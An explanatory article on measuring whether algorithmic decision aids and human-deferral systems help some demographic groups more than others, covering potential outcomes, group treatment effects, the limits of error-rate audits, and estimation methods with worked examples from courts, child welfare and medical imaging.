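# When Algorithmic Decision Support Helps One Group and Not Another: Measuring Uneven Effects and Judging Their Fairness

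## What does it mean for a decision aid to help one group and not another?

A decision aid is an algorithm that gives a score or recommendation to a person, who then makes the final decision. Hospitals, courts and child-protection agencies use them. For example, an alert may appear on a doctor's screen when a patient's readings look worrying, and the doctor can act on it, look again or dismiss it. In a deferral system, by contrast, a model decides some cases itself and passes the others to a human. Online platforms moderate posts this way when software handles most suspected hate speech alone and sends a small share to human moderators.

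Much of the research on such tools has examined whether the algorithm predicts well and whether it errs more often for one race or sex than for another. Whether these tools improve decisions is a separate question. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of risk scores in criminal courts, considers separately how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and what happens once a judge sees its advice. A tool can predict better than judges and still change very little because judges override it. The review found that judges often override the tools, which have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

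An average effect can also hide very different effects on different people. An aid may improve decisions about men and worsen decisions about women. The worry is greatest for protected groups, which share an attribute covered by discrimination law, such as race, sex or age. Defining "helps one group and not another" precisely requires some terms from the statistics of experiments.

### The treatment is the aid

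Statisticians use the word "treatment" for anything whose effect they want to measure, medical or not. Here the treatment is the introduction of the aid, not the person's race or sex. For example, the question is what changes for women when the judge starts to receive a score, not what would change if the defendant were a man.

A trial in Colorado illustrates how concrete the definition has to be. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied teams of social workers who decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate, in a trial covering 4,681 children. The teams could open a score from 1 to 20, which ranked the child's risk of removal to foster care, but only for a randomly chosen set of households. The treatment was access to the score. Teams wrote the score down in at least 73% of the cases where they had it and were free to disregard it, so the measured effect includes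 any meetings at which nobody looked at it. That effect is useful to an agency deciding whether to install the tool, because the agency cannot make its staff look at the score either.

The effect of a deferral system also has to be defined relative to what the system replaces. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two cases. In one, a platform that moderated every post by software now sends some posts to people. In the other, a hospital where doctors diagnosed every patient now uses a model for some of them. "The effect of the system" means the effect of adding human judgement in the first case and of removing some of it in the second.

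*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) points out that decision aids also differ from drugs in how they reach the patient. A drug acts on the patient whose outcome is measured, whereas an alert goes to the physician and can affect the patient only through what the physician does. An aid can therefore fail one group of patients because its scores are worse for them, or because doctors follow its advice for other patients but ignore it for them, even when the scores are equally good.

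### Potential outcomes and their averages

A decision-maker could handle a case *i*, such as a single patient or defendant, with or without seeing the aid. Statisticians call the two possible results the potential outcomes, Yᵢ(1) with the aid and Yᵢ(0) without it. The effect of the aid on this case is the difference, Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0).

Nobody can normally observe that difference, because the doctor who has seen the alert cannot also diagnose the same patient at the same moment without having seen it. Only one of the two potential outcomes occurs, so researchers estimate averages across many cases instead.

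The broadest is the average treatment effect, or ATE, the mean difference between the two potential outcomes over all cases. With E for the mean,

ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)].

The conditional average treatment effect, or CATE, is the same mean among cases that share some stated characteristics X, for instance women over 60 with a prior heart attack:

CATE(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

When group membership G is the only characteristic in the condition, the CATE is a group effect:

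τ(g) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | G = g].

The difference in effects between groups A and B is τ(A) − τ(B). The aid works evenly across the two groups on a given outcome if this difference is zero.

EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, a guide for people who run experiments, warns against defining groups by anything the treatment could have changed. A study can measure the aid's effect among women, because the aid does not change who is a woman. Measuring its effect among patients whom the doctor referred could mislead, because the aid may have changed who got a referral. The patients referred with the aid would then be different people from those referred without it.

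The effect of working "with the aid" may also change over time. After six months with a new alert, a doctor may trust it too much or have stopped reading it, so an effect measured for a group in the first week may not hold a year later. Wang and Baiocchi separate the effect of a first exposure from the effect after habituation, and they found that only 51 of the 274 randomized trials they reviewed dealt with such changes.

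### An average gain that hides a loss

Suppose a clinic sees 800 patients from group A and 200 from group B. Without the aid, doctors decide correctly for 70% of patients in each group. With it, they decide correctly for 80% of group A and 68% of group B.

| | Patients | Correct without the aid | Correct with the aid | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 560 (70%) | 640 (80%) | +10 points |
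| Group B | 200 | 140 (70%) | 136 (68%) | −2 points |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 700 (70%) | 776 (77.6%) | +7.6 points |

The ATE is the average of the group effects, weighted by the size of each group: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−2) = 7.6 points. A clinic could correctly report that accuracy rose from 70% to 77.6%, even though its patients in group B are slightly worse off than before. Losses in a small group are easy to miss because the group has little weight in the average. With these two group effects, the average would be negative only if B made up more than five sixths of all patients.

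The difference in effects is 10 − (−2) = 12 points. Telling whether the aid harmed either group also requires the effect on each. Gains of 20 points for A and 8 for B also differ by 12, but in that case the aid helps both groups.

Results with the aid in place are also not enough to calculate the difference in effects. In the example, the final gap between 80% and 68% equals that difference only because both groups started at 70%. If doctors had been right for just 60% of group B before, the final gap would still be 12 points, but B would have gained 8 points and the difference in effects would be 2. This is one reason why fairness measures that compare error rates between groups do not show whether an aid helped those groups.

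Group effects are also averages. An effect of zero for women may mean that the aid had no effect on any woman, or that it helped younger women and harmed older ones by amounts that cancel out.

### Which outcome?

So far Y has meant whether the decision was correct. It could equally be the decision itself or what later happens to the person, and whether the aid works evenly can depend on this choice.

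Suppose the clinic's doctors are deciding whether to refer each patient to a specialist, and they refer 40% of each group with or without the aid. The aid can still change which patients they refer. In group A, it leads them to refer 40 ill patients they would have missed, in place of 40 healthy ones. Each swap corrects two mistakes, which accounts for the 80 additional correct decisions in the table. In group B, it leads them to refer two healthy patients in place of two ill ones, which accounts for the four additional mistakes. An evaluator who looks only at referral rates would find zero effect in both groups and conclude that the aid affects them equally.

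In a field experiment, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, gave a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, a risk score in some bail hearings and withheld it in others. They could see whether the score made the judge's bail decisions harsher or more lenient. That alone could not show whether the decisions were better, because the judge aims to be lenient towards people who pose little risk and cautious towards the rest.

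Correctness is closer to what people care about, but measuring it requires a standard. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), a later analysis of the Dane County trial, scores each bail decision against what the defendant would do if released without having to deposit money. A judge can then make two kinds of mistake: requiring cash from someone who would not have offended, or releasing someone without it who goes on to offend. Plain accuracy counts the two as equally bad. The paper varies how much weight each mistake gets, and the verdict on an aid can change as a result. If the aid leads to less unneeded cash bail but more offences after release in one group, and the reverse in another, which group it has helped depends on the weights.

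A correct decision may still do the person no good. If accuracy rose by 10 points in both groups but the specialists near group B had a year's waiting list, the aid would improve decisions equally in both groups without improving health equally. In the Colorado trial, the investigation rate alone would have suggested that the tool did nothing, because teams with the score investigated about as many families overall as teams without it. Yet hospital admissions for injury fell by 21% among children whose cases went to teams with the score, from an average of 0.17 per child to about 0.13. The estimate for injuries alone is a little uncertain (p = 0.068), though a broader index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment also fell (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills attribute the improvement to a better choice of families to visit.

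Whether an aid helps two groups equally also depends on how the effect is measured. Suppose the aid cuts missed diagnoses from 40% to 20% in one group and from 20% to 10% in another. It halves the misses in both groups, so the effect is equal as a ratio, but the first group gains 20 percentage points and the second gains 10. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) quotes the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, who notes that where effects exist, usually no more than one measure of effect will be uniform across groups, and often none will. Percentage points have the advantage of showing how many people benefit, since 20 points is 20 patients in every hundred. If an evaluation reports only ratios, readers have to work out that number from the starting rates.

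### A group effect is a description

The clinic's aid costs group B two points of accuracy. It does not follow that being in group B is the reason.

Suppose the aid reads scans. For patients in both groups, it raises a doctor's accuracy by 12 points when the scan comes from a new scanner and lowers it by 8 points when the scan comes from an old one. If 90% of group A's scans come from new scanners but only 30% of group B's do, the average effect is 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 8 = 10 points for group A and 0.3 × 12 − 0.7 × 8 = −2 points for group B, as in the table. Group membership itself does not cause this difference, which disappears when we compare patients scanned on the same kind of scanner.

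Epidemiologists have names for the two ideas. VanderWeele (2009), in *On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification*, speaks of effect modification when the effect of one intervention varies between groups of people, and of interaction when two interventions together do something other than the sum of what each does alone. In the notation above, effect modification means that

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | G = A] ≠ E[Y(1) − Y(0) | G = B].

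Only the aid changes here, and G merely sorts the cases. For interaction one has to imagine setting the group as well, so that Y(1, A) is the outcome with the aid if the person were made a member of A, and to ask whether

E[Y(1, A) − Y(0, A)] ≠ E[Y(1, B) − Y(0, B)].

In VanderWeele's example of a drug trial, the drug's benefit depends on a gene that is correlated with hair colour. The drug's effect will therefore differ between hair colours, but dyeing a patient's hair will not change how well the drug works for that patient.

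The second comparison, which involves changing a person's group, is often hard to make sense of when the group is defined by a protected attribute. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* gives the example of asking whether weekly religious service affects people born in Australia differently from people born in Egypt, which makes sense without imagining a change in anyone's birthplace. The same is largely true of race and sex. Researchers still confuse the two comparisons. *The use of race and ethnicity in air pollution epidemiology*, a review of work centred on California, reports that 23 of 107 studies that asked whether effects varied by race or ethnicity described their analysis only in terms such as "interaction" or "stratification".

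The distinction determines what an analyst should adjust for. An analyst who wants to know whether the aid serves group B should not adjust for scanner type, because B's patients do get the older machines and the two-point loss that results. Adjusting would show no difference between the groups, which is correct for patients on equal equipment but hides the loss to patients in group B. An analyst who wants to know why B loses, and how to fix it, has to examine the scanners, and would find that the clinic could remove the loss by replacing the older ones without changing the algorithm.

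## Why can error rates by group not answer the question?

Fairness audits usually report accuracy rates with the aid in place. As the clinic example showed, these rates do not measure how much the aid changed accuracy.

### What the usual measures describe

Take a risk score that flags some defendants as likely to offend if a judge releases them. An audit would typically compare groups on one or more of these measures:

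- The selection rate is the share of a group that receives a given decision, in this case a flag.
- The false positive rate is the share of people with a flag among those who would not offend.
- The false negative rate is the share of people without a flag among those who would offend.
- Calibration is the match between scores and outcomes. If a score is calibrated within each group, about 30% of the people with a score of 30% go on to offend, whichever group they belong to.

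Many formal definitions of fairness grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in US courts, and these definitions can conflict. Suppose 50 of 100 people in group A would offend, but 20 of 100 in group B. A tool has false positive and false negative rates of 20% in both groups. It flags 50 people in A, of whom 40 would offend, and 32 people in B, of whom 16 would offend. The error rates are equal, but a flag is right 80% of the time in A and 50% in B. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, a tool generally cannot equalise both the error rates and the reliability of a flag when the groups offend at different rates.

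Error rates by group do not include a comparison with what would have happened without the aid. Rates calculated from the algorithm's output leave out the judge, while rates calculated from the judge's final decisions cover only a courtroom where the aid is already in use. Laufer (2020), in *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments*, points out that most tests used to validate risk assessment tools rely on measurement at a single point in time.

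### The gap before and the gap after

Let Y now equal 1 if a decision is wrong and 0 if it is right. A group's effect τ(g) is then the change in its error rate, so a negative number is an improvement. By definition,

E[Y(1) | G = g] = E[Y(0) | G = g] + τ(g).

Subtracting this equation for group A from the same equation for group B gives

E[Y(1) | B] − E[Y(1) | A] = (E[Y(0) | B] − E[Y(0) | A]) + (τ(B) − τ(A)),

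or, in words,

gap after = gap before + difference in effects.

An audit of a working system measures only the gap after. Two invented hospital aids show how misleading that can be.

| | Errors before | Errors after | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan aid, group A | 30% | 20% | −10 points |
| Scan aid, group B | 15% | 20% | +5 points |
| Scan aid, gap (B − A) | −15 points | 0 | +15 points |
| Triage aid, group A | 25% | 15% | −10 points |
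| Triage aid, group B | 40% | 20% | −20 points |
| Triage aid, gap (B − A) | +15 points | +5 points | −10 points |

An auditor who saw only the middle column would approve the scan aid, although it causes five more errors per hundred patients in group B. The same auditor would object to the triage aid, although it helps group B twice as much as group A. If the hospital then withdrew the triage aid, group B's error rate would go back to 40%.

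A gap can also grow while both groups gain. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, ran an online experiment in which 2,140 members of the public made simulated government decisions, about half of them on pretrial detention. Showing a risk score lowered the average chance of detention from 38.7% to 35.9% for white defendants and from 47.7% to 45.5% for Black defendants. If less detention counts as a benefit, white defendants gained 2.8 points and Black defendants 2.2, while the gap between the averages widened from 9.0 to 9.6 points. The paper's own figure for the overall disparity rose more, from 8.8% to 10.4%. Each fall is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.014 and 0.007), but these p-values are not evidence that the two falls differ from each other.

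The identity requires a rate that covers the same people with and without the aid. The false positive rate does this as long as the aid does not change who would offend if released, but the share of detained people who would have offended does not, because the aid changes who is detained. A change in that share therefore combines the effect of better or worse decisions with the effect of counting different people.

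### Three numbers behind the effect of advice

Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, offer a simple model of how advice changes errors. For a given kind of case, let h be the error of an unaided human, a the error of the algorithm, and w, between 0 and 1, the weight that the human's own judgement keeps once the advice is on the screen. The error of the human with the aid is

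c = (1 − w)a + wh.

Subtracting h gives the effect of the aid on that kind of case:

c − h = (1 − w)(a − h).

So in this model, an aid can affect two groups differently only if the groups differ in how accurate the algorithm is, how accurate unaided humans are, or how much humans follow the advice. The table varies one of these at a time, using invented numbers.

| What differs | Human alone (A, B) | Algorithm (A, B) | Weight on human (A, B) | Effect on A | Effect on B |
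|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's accuracy | 30%, 30% | 10%, 25% | 0.5, 0.5 | −10 points | −2.5 points |
| Unaided accuracy | 30%, 15% | 20%, 20% | 0, 0 | −10 points | +5 points |
| Following of advice | 30%, 30% | 10%, 10% | 0.25, 0.75 | −15 points | −5 points |

In one of the paper's examples, doctors grade disease on a scale from 0 to 5, using two equally common kinds of patient record. For one kind, the aid cuts the doctors' average error from 1.15 grades to 0.44. For the other, it raises the error from 0.35 to 0.46. The overall average error falls from 0.75 to 0.45, and the gap between the two kinds of record almost disappears. Both the average and a fairness audit would therefore look excellent, even though half of the patients would get worse diagnoses than before.

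Donahue and colleagues also prove that if a human using an algorithm makes fewer errors on average than either would alone, the algorithm cannot have improved the human's accuracy on every kind of case. To do that, it would have to be more accurate than the human on every kind, and adding the human's judgement could then only make the result worse than the algorithm's own.

The proof assumes that, on each kind of case, the aided human's error lies between the unaided human's and the algorithm's. It also concerns kinds of case, which need not match protected groups. In the example, if men and women had the same mix of the two kinds of record, the aid would benefit both sexes on average.

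### The algorithm is less accurate for one group

Ordinary audits test an algorithm's accuracy directly, so they come closer to detecting worse advice for one group than to detecting other sources of uneven effects. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 11 studies of pretrial risk tools, which found broadly similar performance across racial and ethnic groups. Three of the studies, however, reported weaker prediction for defendants of colour. The comparison was based on whether a flag is equally reliable in each group, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi warn that comparing false positive and false negative rates might have led to a different conclusion. They also note that a tool that ignores sex can overstate women's risk of reoffending.

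Even these comparisons are uncertain, because studies often use rearrest to measure reoffending, and rearrest depends partly on how many police officers are looking for crime. More importantly, testing a tool's predictions cannot show how much benefit a group loses when the tool's advice about its members is less accurate. If judges ignored the bad advice, the group would lose little.

### People already did better or worse for one group

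An algorithm that is equally accurate for everyone can still have uneven effects. In the table's middle row, it makes errors in 20% of cases in both groups, and doctors adopt its answers. Group A gains because its doctors used to make more errors than that, and group B loses because its doctors used to make fewer. This happened with the scan aid, and an audit of the algorithm alone would have found nothing wrong.

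People's existing beliefs about a group matter as well as their error rates. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2023), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, a conference paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, model a person who overestimates the difference between two groups. Suppose the person believes that men outscore women on a test by δ = 10 points, when the true difference is Δ = 2. If the algorithm gives only one average for men and women together, the person learns about the general level of scores but not about the difference, and still believes it is 10 points.

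If the algorithm gives separate averages, the believed difference becomes, on average,

(s²δ + ½nvΔ) / (s² + ½nv),

where n is the number of past cases, half from each group, s² is the variance of individual scores, and v measures how unsure the person was about each group's average to begin with. This is a weighted average of the old belief and the truth. If ½nv is three times s², the believed difference falls from 10 points to (10 + 3 × 2)/4 = 4. More data would bring it closer to 2.

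The algorithm that ignores sex leads to the larger disparity when this person uses it, even though it looks fairer when judged on its own because it predicts the same score for a man and a woman who are otherwise alike. This result depends on the person revising beliefs as a statistician would, which real people may not do.

Gillis and colleagues tested the idea with 1,241 online participants, who made 14,248 guesses about how well people had done on a maths test. For each test-taker, participants saw age, sex and education, along with the average score of other test-takers. The researchers randomly varied whether that average covered both sexes together or only the test-taker's own sex. The women had done better on the test, but participants who saw the joint averages guessed higher scores for the men, on average, after the researchers weighted the profiles to match the real mix of test-takers.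 With separate averages, the difference between guesses for men and women was indistinguishable from zero.

The reason differed somewhat from the one in the model. When the researchers compared men and women of similar age and education, they found that participants with the joint averages rated them about equally but underestimated the performance of educated women, particularly older ones. In this comparison, separate averages made the guesses more accurate but increased the absolute difference between the sexes, so whether separate averages reduced the disparity depends on how it is measured. The paper calls these results preliminary. Every participant also saw some kind of average, so the experiment compares two designs of an aid and cannot show how either would affect women compared with no aid.

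### People follow the advice more for one group

Responsiveness is how far a person's decision shifts when they see the algorithm's advice. Some of the first experiments to compare responsiveness between races date from 2018 and 2019, when most research on the fairness of risk scores still examined the algorithm alone.

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, recruited 554 people online, who made 13,850 predictions about whether real defendants had missed court or been rearrested after release. Each person judged 25 defendants from descriptions that included race. A random part of the group also saw a risk score, which did not use race. For each defendant, the researchers measured the score's influence as

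(t − u) / (r − u),

where u is the average prediction of people without the score, t the average prediction of people with it, and r the score itself. If people without the score say 40%, the score is 60% and people who see it say 50%, its influence is 0.5.

When the score was lower than participants' unaided predictions, its influence was almost the same for Black and white defendants (0.61 and 0.60). When the score was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white defendants (p = 0.02), so participants were more willing to raise their estimates of risk for Black defendants. Some of the difference came from prior convictions, which were more common among the Black defendants. The score had already taken these into account, so participants who raised their estimates because of them were counting them twice.

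The same experiment shows that a gap in final error rates doesn't tell us whether a score helped one group more than another. Participants who saw the score had a false positive rate of 18.3% for Black defendants and 9.0% for white defendants. Yet seeing the score moved participants 39.3% of the way from their unaided false positive rate to the algorithm's lower one for Black defendants, and 39.5% of the way for white defendants. That share corresponds to 1 − w in the formula above, so by this measure people used the advice equally well for both groups. The gains in percentage points could still differ, because the distance to the algorithm's rate may be longer for one group.

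How the advice is presented also matters. Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* compared several formats in a second experiment, with 1,156 people judging defendants. When people just saw the score and it was higher than the unaided average, its influence was 0.50 for Black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. When people had to make their own prediction first and could revise it after seeing the score, the difference shrank from 0.38 to 0.07. Part of this drop may come from the calculation, which in that format used each person's own first prediction as the baseline instead of other people's average. However, the racial difference in how far people departed from the score, which can be measured without a baseline, also fell, from 2.3 percentage points to 0.6.

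Advice can also change how people weigh risk against other concerns. In the 2021 experiment, Green and Chen had some participants estimate risk and others decide whom to detain, to compare decisions at the same level of perceived risk. Each extra 10 points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. The score made a defendant with a perceived risk of 30% less likely to be detained, and one at 60% more likely. Because participants saw Black defendants as riskier on average, this shift benefited Black defendants less. In simulations that isolated the shift, the racial gap in detention was 7.5 points, compared with 5.6 if the score had changed only people's estimates of risk.

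All of these participants were members of the public doing a short online task that did not affect any defendant's liberty. The evidence on judges comes from the Dane County trial and from court records in places such as Kentucky and Virginia, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi consider it thin.

### One group's cases reach a human less often

In a deferral system, the model also determines which cases go to human reviewers. Suppose a platform adds reviewers to a fully automated system, and they correct 20 errors in every 100 cases they receive. If the system defers 15% of group A's cases and 5% of group B's, errors fall by 3 points in A and 1 point in B, even though the reviewers do equally good work for both. If the reviewers instead made more errors than the model on the deferred cases, group B would be harmed less because a smaller share of its cases is deferred.

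Such systems defer some types of cases far more often than others. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where the model had to say whether a patient had a collapsed lung. The rarer class made up 3.21% of the training images. When the methods were set to defer a tenth of all cases, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the cases in that class. For other tasks, the researchers made one class artificially rare in the training data. When they did this in a task that involved classifying offensive posts, that class rose from about half of the deferred cases to about nine tenths.

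These classes are correct answers, such as a diagnosis, not groups of people. Members of a protected group that is rare in the training data might also be deferred more often, if the model is less confident about them, or less often, if it is confident and wrong. The X-ray results don't show which is more likely, so there is little evidence that deferral affects protected groups unequally in this way.

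### The mix of deferred cases changes how well people work

The platform example depends on the assumption that reviewers correct the same share of errors whatever the system sends them. Pesenti and colleagues tested that assumption with 226 online participants, who each classified 150 galaxy images as smooth or non-smooth. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a set that was evenly mixed, 90% smooth or 90% non-smooth. All three sets came from the same two pools, so none was systematically harder than the others.

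Participants did worse on whichever kind of image was common. They classified 62% of smooth images correctly when nine in ten images were smooth, 72% when the mix was even, and 79% when only one in ten was smooth. This is the opposite of a well-known problem in airport and cancer screening, where people tend to miss rare targets. The researchers suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the two uneven sets, participants who switched answers after a long run were more often wrong, although this analysis was exploratory.

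If something similar happened in a hospital, doctors would become worse at recognising disease when most of the scans in their queue showed it. A group whose deferred scans mostly showed disease would then suffer more of the extra errors than a group with an even mix. Extending the result from galaxies to patients is conjecture, because the participants were not experts and received no feedback, and the study did not compare demographic groups.

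## How is the effect of deferring to a human measured for each group?

The effects of a deferral system can be easier to measure than those of a decision aid, because with a decision aid one of the two potential outcomes is always missing. When a platform passes a post to a moderator, its software can still classify the post without the moderator knowing, so an auditor with both answers can compare them case by case. Palomba and colleagues based their framework for measuring the effects of deferral on this comparison, and added another method for audits in which the model's answers are missing.

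### Where deferral systems come from

The idea of letting a model decline hard cases goes back to Chow's work in the 1950s. Rejection learning, which grew out of that work, sets a fixed penalty for each case the model declines. The model then declines the cases where its expected loss from errors is greater than the penalty. The penalty does not depend on who will handle the case next, or how well.

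Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, replaced the fixed penalty with the losses of the actual human and called the result learning to defer. If D is 1 for a case that goes to the human and 0 otherwise, the loss on each case is

(1 − D) × (model's loss) + D × (human's loss).

They give the example of a model that is bad at recognising melanomas without pigment. Under rejection learning, it would pass these cases to a doctor, but it should keep them if the doctor is even worse at it. Similarly, if a doctor's decisions are more biased against a group than the model's, the model should probably defer fewer of that group's cases.

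Madras and colleagues tested the method on COMPAS data and health insurance records, using other trained models in place of judges and doctors. In one test, they made the simulated judge less reliable for younger defendants by flipping each of its predictions about them with 30% probability. Systems that had learned to defer sent this judge fewer cases involving younger defendants and more involving older ones. Unequal deferral rates can therefore be an intended result of training and may protect a group. To find out whether they do, an auditor has to measure what deferral changes for each group.

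### Scores, thresholds and two answers

Most deferral systems give each case a reject score, which is higher when the human seems more likely than the model to be right. Some base the score only on the model's uncertainty, while others also predict whether the human will be right. Cases that score at or above a threshold go to the human. The system's coverage is the share of cases left to the model. For 80% coverage, a developer can set the threshold at the 80th percentile of the scores from past cases. Because the coverage target applies to all cases together, one threshold may defer 30% of one group's cases and 10% of another's.

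Palomba and colleagues treat sending a case to the human as the treatment. From here on, let Y be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so that a positive effect is an improvement. Y(1) is 1 if the human gets the case right, and Y(0) is 1 if the model does. The effect on a single case, Y(1) − Y(0), is 1 if the human corrects the model's mistake, −1 if the human replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong.

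### When the auditor has the model's answers

A developer who audits a system internally can usually run the model on the deferred cases too. If the correct answers are also known, the auditor has both potential outcomes for every deferred case and can calculate the average effect on them:

τ_D = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1].

The version for group *g* averages over that group's deferred cases only:

τ_D(g) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1, G = g].

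An auditor can estimate the effect for each group by counting how many deferred cases the humans got right and how many the model would have got right. Suppose a hospital's system defers 100 scans of women. If the doctors get 80 right and the model would have got 65 right, the effect is 0.15, or 15 more correct readings per 100 deferred scans. The auditor does not have to worry that deferred scans are harder than others, because the doctors and the model are compared on the same scans.

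The effect can also be negative. Palomba and colleagues applied seven deferral methods to several datasets, including one of galaxy images that the model classified more accurately than people did. Using the most accurate method to send about 80% of the galaxy images to people lowered accuracy on those images by 8.2 points.

### Deferral rate times effect

Deferral changes nothing for the cases that the model keeps. A group's total gain over the model alone therefore comes entirely from its deferred cases. The system's answer is right or wrong according to

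Y = D × Y(1) + (1 − D) × Y(0),

so the gain on each case is

Y − Y(0) = D × [Y(1) − Y(0)].

This is zero whenever D is 0. Its average over a whole group is therefore the share of cases with D = 1, multiplied by the average effect among them:

total gain for g = P(D = 1 | G = g) × τ_D(g).

Palomba and colleagues prove this for all cases together, and the same proof works within a group. For the galaxy images, 80% of −8.2 points is −6.6 points, which matches the fall in accuracy from 84.3% with the model alone to 77.7%.

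The formula matters most when groups differ in how often the system defers their cases.

| | Deferral rate | Effect per deferred case | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30% | 0.10 | 3 points |
| Group B | 10% | 0.20 | 2 points |

Each deferral helps group B twice as much as group A, yet group A gains more overall. An auditor can compare the effects per deferred case to learn whether reviewers help group B as much when they see its cases, and use the total gain to learn how much the whole system improves decisions about group B.

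The auditor can also split the one-point difference in total gains into two parts, using the averages of the two deferral rates (20%) and of the two effects (0.15):

(0.30 − 0.10) × 0.15 + 0.20 × (0.10 − 0.20) = 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01.

Group A's higher deferral rate puts it 3 points ahead, but its smaller effect per case cuts that lead to 1 point. Deferring 30% of group B's cases would probably give that group less than 6 points, because the extra cases would have lower reject scores and the human's advantage on them would probably be smaller.

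An auditor can also use the formula without seeing the model's answer to each deferred case. If the developer discloses a group's deferral rate and the accuracy of both the system and the model alone for that group, the auditor can divide the gain in accuracy by the deferral rate to get the effect per deferred case.

### Men's and women's chest X-rays

Palomba and colleagues used this approach to compare men and women in a dataset of about 4,400 chest X-rays. The task was to say whether an image showed an airspace opacity, a cloudy area where something other than air fills part of the lung. They took DenseNet121, a standard image-recognition network, trained it further on X-rays, and combined it with each deferral method. They kept a fifth of the images, about 880, for testing. Several experts had labelled each image, and the researchers picked one label at random to serve as the human's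 answer.

With the most accurate method and 80% coverage, deferring to the expert raised accuracy on men's deferred scans by 26.2 percentage points. The corresponding estimate for women was 14.5 points. The women's estimates were positive but smaller than the men's at every level of coverage, and none was significantly different from zero after a strict correction for the hundreds of tests in the paper. The paper concludes that the system "benefits male patients but not female patients". This conclusion is stronger than the results support, because 14.5 points would be a large benefit if it is real, and the tests compare each group's effect with zero rather than comparing the two groups' effects with each other.

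The pattern also depends on the deferral method. At the same coverage, the estimated effect was larger for men with five of the seven methods and larger for women with the other two. All seven used the same test images and the same pool of expert labels, so differences between the patients or the experts cannot fully explain the pattern.

The published figures also allow a rough estimate of the total gains. Each overall effect is an average of the men's and women's effects, weighted by the number of cases, which implies that men made up about 53% of the test images and 55% of the deferred ones. The system therefore deferred roughly 19% of men's scans and 17% of women's. Multiplying these rates by the effects per deferred scan gives total gains of about 5 points for men and 2.5 for women. Almost all of this difference comes from the effect per deferred scan.

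All of these gains are relative to the model working alone. A hospital where experts used to read every scan would need to compare the system with the experts instead. Across all test images, the experts were right 87.1% of the time, the model alone 83.2%, and the system at 80% coverage 87.0%. Compared with having experts read every image, the system saved about four fifths of their work and left accuracy almost unchanged.

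The comparison by sex then looks quite different. When coverage is zero, every scan goes to an expert, so the effect at that setting is the experts' advantage over the model on all scans, which was 6.2 points for men and 1.2 for women. Subtracting these from the total gains gives the last column.

| | Experts minus model | System minus model | System minus experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | +6.2 points | about +5 points | about −1 point |
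| Women | +1.2 points | about +2.5 points | about +1 point |

The system helps men more than women when compared with the model, but women more than men when compared with the experts. The differences in the last column amount to about half a dozen patients of each sex and could easily be due to chance. Still, an auditor could reach opposite conclusions about which group a system favours by choosing a different baseline. The comparison with experts was possible only because the dataset contains an expert's answer for every scan. In a working hospital, nobody would have read the scans that were not deferred.

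### When the model's answers are missing

An outside auditor may not be able to get the model's answers for deferred cases. Running the model may be expensive, or its owner may refuse to release answers that the system never used.

The effect of deferring to a human is measured by comparing the human's accuracy on the deferred cases with the accuracy the model would have had on the same cases. Comparing it with the model's accuracy on the other cases is misleading, because the system defers the cases the model is predicted to get wrong more often. Suppose doctors get 75% of the deferred scans right and the model gets 90% of the rest right. The doctors look worse, but the model might have got only half of the deferred scans right, in which case deferring them raised accuracy by 25 percentage points.

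Regression discontinuity can avoid this problem when a rule assigns a treatment to everyone whose score is above a cutoff. The method dates from 1960, and *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo and Titiunik, 2021) describes how it became one of the most trusted ways to estimate effects without an experiment. In a well-known application, the US government helped the 300 poorest counties apply in 1965 for funding from Head Start, a programme for poor children. The 301st county was almost as poor as the 300th but got no such help, so counties just outside the cutoff show roughly what would have happened to those just inside it without the help. *Leveraging Covariates in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo and Palomba, 2025) recounts that earlier research found the help reduced deaths from causes that the programme's health services could affect. Among children aged five to nine,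 these deaths fell from about 3.2 to 1.9 per 100,000.

In a deferral system, the reject score plays the part of the poverty ranking. Suppose the threshold is 0.70. The model keeps a case that scores 0.699 and a human gets one that scores 0.701, although the two are about equally hard. If the model is right on 80% of cases just below the threshold and humans are right on 86% of cases just above it, deferral raises accuracy by 6 points for cases at the threshold. With K for the reject score and κ for the threshold, the effect is

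τ_RD = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | K = κ],

and the auditor estimates it as the jump in observed accuracy at κ. The usual procedure is to fit one line to the cases just below the threshold and another to those just above, then measure the gap between the lines where they meet it. The auditor has to choose how far from the threshold to go, a distance called the bandwidth. A narrow bandwidth keeps the cases comparable but leaves fewer of them.

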